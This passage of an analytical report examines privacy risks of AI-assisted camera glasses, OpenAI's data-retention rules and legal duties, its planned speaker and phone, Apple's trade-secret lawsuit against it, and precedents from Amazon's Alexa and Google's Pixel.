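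Some bystanders don't mind being near people who wear these glasses. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 people who had been near someone wearing such a device, conducted over 12 sessions in cafés. Most were either indifferent or negative. Many wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording, and how much they minded depended partly on what they were doing at the time. The study is small and old, and the glasses of that period looked much stranger than Ray-Bans, so people noticed them more easily.

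### Recording lights, blurred faces and glasses without cameras

Makers usually respond to concerns about recording by adding a light that shows when the device is recording. In 2021, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Facebook, now Meta, had not shown through thorough field tests that the light on its first Ray-Ban glasses gave people effective notice. Meta gave the next model a larger light.

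Experiments with laptops suggest that the regulator's concern was justified. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people notice the light beside a webcam. Only 45% noticed it while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it. A blinking light at eye level may attract more attention than a steady one above a screen, but someone across a street in sunshine has a worse view than someone sitting at a desk.

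People can also tamper with the light. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging about $60 to disable it on Ray-Ban Meta glasses while leaving the camera working. Meta's firmware stops video if someone blocks or removes the light, according to Tom's Guide. That should defeat tape, and also the hobbyist's method if the firmware can reliably detect a light disabled from the inside.

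Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has asked makers to go further by adding lights that nobody can disable and software that automatically blurs people's faces unless they have given informed consent, TechRadar reported. It also rejected the idea that telling customers to behave well counts as a safety policy. The regulator acknowledged that camera glasses can be very valuable to people who are blind or have poor sight.

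Blurring faces is the most practical form of on-device processing for an assistant like ChatGPT. A phone can find faces in a photograph and blur them before sending the picture to a data centre. ChatGPT could still answer a question about a restaurant's opening hours just as well. The phone would miss some faces, however. The maker would also need exceptions, because a blind wearer who asked whether a friend was smiling would otherwise get no useful answer.

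**Leaving out the camera** prevents glasses from taking photographs. Will Wang, the chief executive of Even Realities, told Gizmodo that his company left it out on principle, not because of engineering or price. Nothing's first glasses will reportedly have no camera either. But these products can still record sound. Even Realities' glasses use a microphone to transcribe speech, and a transcript of a private conversation can do more harm than a picture of the people having it.

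### Where the data goes

Suppose a stranger is standing in the doorway when a wearer photographs a restaurant to ask about its opening hours. The maker's phone app sends the picture to OpenAI. Apple or Google controls the app's permissions and may receive a copy if the app saves the picture to a photo library that the phone backs up. If the maker uses client delegation with another company's model, the picture goes to that company instead, under its rules. The stranger has no account with any of these companies and probably does not know which ones are involved.

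How OpenAI may use the picture depends on whose account the request uses. When the maker uses the API, OpenAI does not train its models on the data unless the maker opts in. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI normally keeps logs, which may include the questions and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. GPT-Live does not store recordings of sessions by default. If a maker turns storage on, OpenAI keeps the recording for 30 days, and the maker cannot delete it sooner through the API. The text model that reads the photograph has separate rules, and its usual interface stores responses for at least 30 days unless the maker turns that off.

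A maker can also apply for Zero Data Retention. If OpenAI approves the application, it does not keep customers' content after processing a request. It still scans every image for signs of child sexual abuse and keeps any that its software flags so that a person can review them. These could include innocent family photographs flagged by mistake.

Different rules apply when people use their own ChatGPT accounts, as they do when glasses serve as a headset for the ChatGPT app. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the consumer terms let OpenAI use all content to provide, develop and improve its services. On personal plans, OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. According to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions.

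| | Maker's app, using the API | Wearer's own ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on training | The maker; off by default | The wearer; on by default on personal plans |
| How long OpenAI keeps content | Usually up to 30 days, longer for some features, or not at all with approval | Until the wearer deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Who answers a bystander's request for deletion | The maker | OpenAI |

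The wearer has more control in the right-hand column, but the bystander has none in either column. If OpenAI offers account access on other makers' glasses, a photograph of a stranger could go from being excluded from training by default to being included, unless OpenAI writes separate rules for pictures from wearables.

Stored conversations can also reach people the user never had in mind. Hundreds of contractors have reportedly read ChatGPT transcripts, some containing personal information, to improve its answers (Ferreira, 2026, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*). In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI later drew a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations dating from December 2022 to November 2024.

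### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), OpenAI is the processor for data that business customers send it, so a glasses maker using the API would normally be the controller.

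The maker would then need a legal basis for processing pictures of strangers. It would have to tell people about the processing, collect no more data than necessary and answer requests for access or deletion. It would probably also have to assess the risks in writing before launch. Using faces to identify people requires explicit consent or another narrow exception. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

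**OpenAI**, as processor, would have to follow the maker's instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the maker. Under its contract, the maker takes on the harder problem by promising that it has obtained all the consents the law requires. OpenAI also assumes in the contract that customers will not send sensitive data except when users include it unexpectedly. That assumption is reasonable for an office chatbot but fits camera glasses badly, because people wear them into clinics, places of worship and other people's homes.

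When people use their own ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI decides much more about how the data is used and would be a controller itself. Wearers may have duties too. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Ryneš* case that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and people there may usually photograph others in public. The rules on recording sound are stricter. Federal law lets someone record a conversation if one participant agrees, but California and about ten other states generally require everyone's agreement when the conversation is private. The AI supplier can be liable as well as the person recording. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a lawsuit over Google's call-centre AI go ahead because Google was allegedly capable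 of using the calls for its own purposes. OpenAI's decision not to train on API data by default may therefore help protect both OpenAI and the device maker.

Illinois has the strictest law on face scans. A company must get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's facial geometry or a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. No maker could get releases from everyone its customers walk past, so in practice the law rules out recognizing strangers. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break their privacy promises, so OpenAI has a legal reason to be careful about what it promises.

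### The promise of "verifiable, auditable guarantees"

In July, Brockman spoke of verifiable guarantees that only the AI could review people's private data. OpenAI has since delivered parts of this to business customers.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems check a customer's related requests for signs of misuse while the content stays on storage the customer controls. If they find something, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used its strongest models. By November OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers that met extra technical requirements.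 Those requirements could burden a small glasses company.

Private Inference comes closer to what Brockman described. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while a model processes them inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can check. Altman announced on 25 November that OpenAI had begun testing the system with a small group of business customers. Users would still have to trust the companies that make the chips. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team responsible for such systems, called the field "an open area of exploration" and listed software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

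Consumers have received much less. In October OpenAI let people lock chosen ChatGPT conversations with a PIN, which hides them from anyone who picks up the phone but does not change how OpenAI stores them or uses them for training (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*). Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explained that ordinary end-to-end encryption lets only the two ends of a conversation read it, and with a chatbot OpenAI is one of the ends. Features such as long-term memory also make stronger protection difficult, because OpenAI needs continued access to the data to provide them. Private Inference might eventually solve the first problem, but an assistant that remembers its user on every device would still need somewhere to store those memories, and OpenAI has not said how it would keep them private.

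## August to December 2026: do OpenAI's own devices compete with its partners?

In early August 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's first device would be a portable, doughnut-shaped speaker. *OpenAI's first smart speaker could come with a bizarre doughnut design* (Pandey, 2026) put the price at $300 to $400, about $100 more than the $200 to $300 The Information had reported in February. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) also gave a price above $300, and Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027* gave the launch year as 2027.

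The speaker will enter a market with cheaper rivals. In June Google released a speaker designed for its Gemini assistant. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that reviewers liked its natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions. He also compared OpenAI's design to ElliQ, a moving companion device for older people that looks like a desk lamp and has prompted its owners with jokes and questions since 2022. In *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money*, Bonifacic (2026) doubted that a speaker would do much for OpenAI's finances.

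A phone may follow within months. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects it to enter mass production in the first half of 2027 with a customized MediaTek chip, according to GeekPark's *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's hardware plans. Kuo is known for getting information from suppliers, who may see orders early but can't know whether OpenAI will release the phone.

In January, OpenAI said it aimed to unveil its first device in the second half of 2026. In an October court filing, it said only that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". No unveiling or further delay appears to have been reported by early December, with less than four weeks of the year left.

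### Apple's lawsuit

OpenAI made that statement in its defence against Apple, which had sued it on 10 July in a federal court in California. Apple also sued io Products, OpenAI chief hardware officer Tang Tan, and Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) accuses the defendants of taking trade secrets. It also accuses Tan and Liu of breaking agreements they signed as Apple employees.

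The most detailed allegations concern Liu. Apple says he kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a software fault still let him open Apple's network storage, which he told a colleague was "so funny". Over several weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards.

Apple alleges that Tan told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". It also claims that OpenAI or its partners persuaded one of Apple's suppliers to use a secret metal-finishing technique by pretending to have Apple's permission.

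More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, by Apple's count. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring them is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. Apple's evidence comes from its own computers and servers, so it is stronger on what people took than on what OpenAI did with it.

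OpenAI replied on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for technical help after he had left. It also said former employees often keep access to Apple's files because Apple fails to revoke it. The messages make Liu's contact with Apple look less secretive, but they don't explain the downloads Apple describes.

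The two companies also disagree about a warning Apple sent in February, which Apple says OpenAI never answered. Emails that OpenAI published show Apple's outside lawyer thanking OpenAI's general counsel for a phone call that never happened. The lawyer had confused him with a former Apple employee. OpenAI says Apple then said it was "resolving any issues", but in the email those words describe the former employee's offer to cooperate. They are therefore poor evidence that Apple had told OpenAI the matter was being dealt with.

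On the day OpenAI replied, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Apple had offered not to seek one if OpenAI accepted five demands. OpenAI agreed to stop any use or disclosure of Apple's confidential information and to preserve evidence, 9to5Mac reported. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections or a search of OpenAI's systems.

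On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila mostly sided with Apple. He ordered OpenAI to answer some of Apple's requests for records early and let Apple question three individuals and company representatives under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported that he called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken".

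At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). He called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask", and Apple's lawyer offered to limit the inspections to a small number of people. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026), published the same day.

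Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Apple. It said a worker who left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. According to OpenAI, the files covered at least one unreleased device, and the worker had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

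In the latest known order, from late October, the judge told OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). He does not appear to have published a decision on the injunction by early December. OpenAI had also asked him to dismiss the whole case.

### What the lawsuit means for OpenAI's devices

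An injunction of the kind Apple requested would stop OpenAI from using Apple's secrets but would not ban the speaker. If the evidence showed that a part or manufacturing process depended on those secrets, OpenAI would have to replace it before selling the device, which could delay the release. The metal-finishing claim looks especially troublesome for OpenAI because a finish is hard to change once a factory has prepared for production.

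OpenAI also needs Apple's cooperation, because many people use ChatGPT on an iPhone and a speaker without a screen will probably need a phone app for setup. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) pointed out that the two companies were still partners in bringing ChatGPT to Apple's products. Apple wrote in a footnote to its complaint that the ChatGPT agreement "is not at issue here".

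Apple has not tied the lawsuit to ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, and doing so would be risky. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice sued Apple, partly over its limits on what other companies' smartwatches can do with an iPhone. A year later the European Commission ordered Apple to open more iPhone functions, including notifications and easier pairing, to other makers' devices. Apple is more likely to give OpenAI no special help than to remove its app. The lack of help would still hurt OpenAI, because an assistant on glasses works best with the kind of background access Apple gives Siri.

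### Why the two efforts might help each other

OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly how its own devices and its partners' fit together. Greg Brockman came closest in July, when he said he wanted one assistant on every device. That is compatible with OpenAI's plans, because its first product is for the home and its own glasses are not due before 2028. For at least a year, glasses makers would sell something OpenAI does not.

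In September Brockman discussed a comparable relationship, OpenAI's with Nvidia, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interview did not cover consumer devices. When the interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked about OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, Brockman said that Nvidia was still OpenAI's preferred supplier and that "everything is complementary". He also said that designing a chip had taught OpenAI things it could not have learned by only advising chip makers.

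That second point applies well to devices. Engineers who have had to make a microphone work across a noisy kitchen should be able to design a better API for companies with the same problem. The comparison with Nvidia is less reassuring for glasses makers. Nvidia can tolerate a customer like OpenAI having its own chip as long as Nvidia has plenty of other buyers, but a glasses maker would be OpenAI's customer and would depend on a supplier that might later sell glasses too.

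OpenAI's own hardware could also show people what the assistant can do when it controls the microphone and camera, and some might then want it in their glasses. Someone could ask the speaker about a recipe at breakfast and continue the conversation in a supermarket through another company's glasses. People would have more reason to keep paying for ChatGPT, and the glasses maker would get a useful feature without building it.

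All of this depends on account access. Until OpenAI offers it on outside makers' glasses, the two efforts have little to offer each other.

### Why they might conflict

Kuo, however, explains the OpenAI phone by arguing that only a phone captures a person's whole situation, including their location, activity and communications, and that a company must control both the operating system and the hardware to offer a complete agent service. Sam Altman made a related argument to his staff in May 2025, when he explained why OpenAI had bought io outright. If they are right, ChatGPT will always work less well on other companies' glasses than on OpenAI's own devices, and OpenAI will have good reason to put its best people on its own products.

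Brockman's September interview gives partners another reason to worry. He said OpenAI had cancelled Sora, its video product, because the company could not make it a priority, and that a company in its position has to "really prune". Support for a few hundred thousand pairs of glasses from small makers would be easy to cut. When Thompson asked whether OpenAI needed its own products to avoid becoming an interchangeable supplier, Brockman talked about fields such as health. He said OpenAI tries to help the other companies in a field it enters, but that "we often do compete very hard".

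The clearest conflict is over price. An outside maker pays OpenAI for every minute its customers spend talking to GPT-Live. On OpenAI's own speaker, those conversations would cost OpenAI only the computing, and a ChatGPT plan the buyer already has could cover them. OpenAI could therefore offer a better deal than any outside maker, even if both used the same model.

Makers also have to trust OpenAI with their plans. To have an assistant ready on launch day, a glasses company may need to show OpenAI the product a year before anyone else sees it. Apple's claim that OpenAI used confidential information to approach suppliers remains unproved, but a careful maker would now want to keep OpenAI's hardware team out of meetings about unreleased products.

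Platform owners could respond to OpenAI's devices by limiting ChatGPT on theirs. They already had a reason to do so, because they had their own assistants to promote, but a ChatGPT phone would give Apple and Google a much stronger one.

No glasses maker appears to have publicly complained about OpenAI's hardware, but that may mean little while OpenAI's first device is an unreleased speaker. Amazon and Google have both sold devices that competed with those of companies using their software, and their experience is a better guide to how partners respond.

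### Amazon's Echo and Alexa

Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker with its Alexa assistant, in November 2014 and put it on general sale in the United States in June 2015. That month it also let outside manufacturers build Alexa into their own products for free. Many did, and by January 2019 Amazon counted more than 150 products with Alexa built in and over 100 million Alexa devices sold. Amazon's own Echo devices remained by far the best-known Alexa products.

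The speaker company Sonos was both a partner and a competitor of Amazon. It released its first speaker with Alexa in October 2017 for $199. Two years later Amazon released the Echo Studio, a speaker for people who care about sound, at the same price. Sonos kept Alexa but added Google's assistant in 2019 and its own voice control in 2022. Its executives accused both Amazon and Google of copying its technology, though Sonos sued only Google.

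Outside makers were therefore willing to work with a rival, but the larger ones avoided relying on it alone. Amazon also gave its own products an advantage. It announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on newer AI models, in February 2025 and offered it first to owners of certain Echo Show displays.

Like Amazon, OpenAI offers an assistant that runs in data centres, doesn't control a major phone operating system, and can be replaced fairly easily by a device maker. Amazon hoped that Alexa would lead people to shop and subscribe, but its devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to documents the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2024. By contrast, OpenAI already has subscribers and charges makers for each minute of use, so it earns revenue when a partner's customers use the assistant heavily. The charge also gives makers a reason, which Alexa's partners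 didn't have, to look for a cheaper assistant.

### Google's Pixel and Android

Google began by relying on other companies to make Android phones. HTC built the first, which went on sale in October 2008. Google then sold Nexus phones that other companies made, and in 2012 it bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion. Less than two years later, it agreed to sell Motorola to Lenovo for about $2.9 billion but kept most of the patents.

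In October 2016 Google tried again with the Pixel, the first phone it presented as its own design. The Pixel was also the first phone with the full Google Assistant, which Google extended to other recent Android phones about four months later. Samsung, the largest Android maker, introduced an assistant called Bixby in March 2017 but went on using Android. The Pixel made up only around 1% of the world's phone shipments in the years that followed and never seriously threatened Samsung. By January 2024 Google was releasing a major search feature on Samsung's new Galaxy S24 at the same time as on the Pixel.

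This is the more encouraging precedent for the first reading, but much of Google's success depended on phone makers needing Android. A phone maker that abandoned it would have lost Google's app store and most of the apps its customers wanted. Glasses makers don't depend on ChatGPT in this way. OpenAI's device business does have the early Pixel's advantage of being too small to take many sales from anyone.

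| | Amazon and Alexa | Google and Android | OpenAI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first | Its own speaker, by seven months | Outside makers, eight years before the Pixel | Outside makers, with its own speaker due in 2027 |
| What makers pay | Nothing for Alexa | Nothing for the basic system | $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live, plus the backend |
| How easily makers can leave | Fairly easily | With great difficulty | Fairly easily |
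| Early access for its own products | Alexa+ began on Echo Show displays | Full Assistant on the Pixel for about four months | GPT-Live in ChatGPT about nine weeks before the API |

The precedents suggest that small makers will accept ChatGPT even if OpenAI sells competing devices, because they need a good assistant more than they fear competition from an OpenAI speaker. Larger companies will probably use ChatGPT as one of several assistants. The conflict will become more serious when OpenAI has its own glasses, or sooner if it releases a phone.

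### What to watch for

The best evidence for the first reading would be another company's glasses that let wearers use their own ChatGPT accounts, with their saved memory and with voice included in their subscription. A public promise to keep partners' product plans from OpenAI's hardware team would also help. Lower prices for GPT-Live would be a weaker sign, because OpenAI might cut them just to match other suppliers.

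Outside makers' wait for new features will be easy to measure. OpenAI took about nine weeks to bring GPT-Live from ChatGPT to the API. A similar wait after the speaker's launch would be no worse than what Android makers accepted in 2017. The second reading would look much stronger if the speaker could use a person's memories and Dot for a year while outside glasses could not, or if OpenAI brought its own glasses forward from 2028 while leaving the interfaces for other makers' glasses unpublished.

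A leak linked Nothing's camera glasses to ChatGPT, and they could reach buyers in 2027, around the same time as OpenAI's speaker. If the glasses ship with Gemini as the main assistant, or with a choice of several, that would suggest that the company sees OpenAI as an ordinary supplier and wants to be able to replace it.
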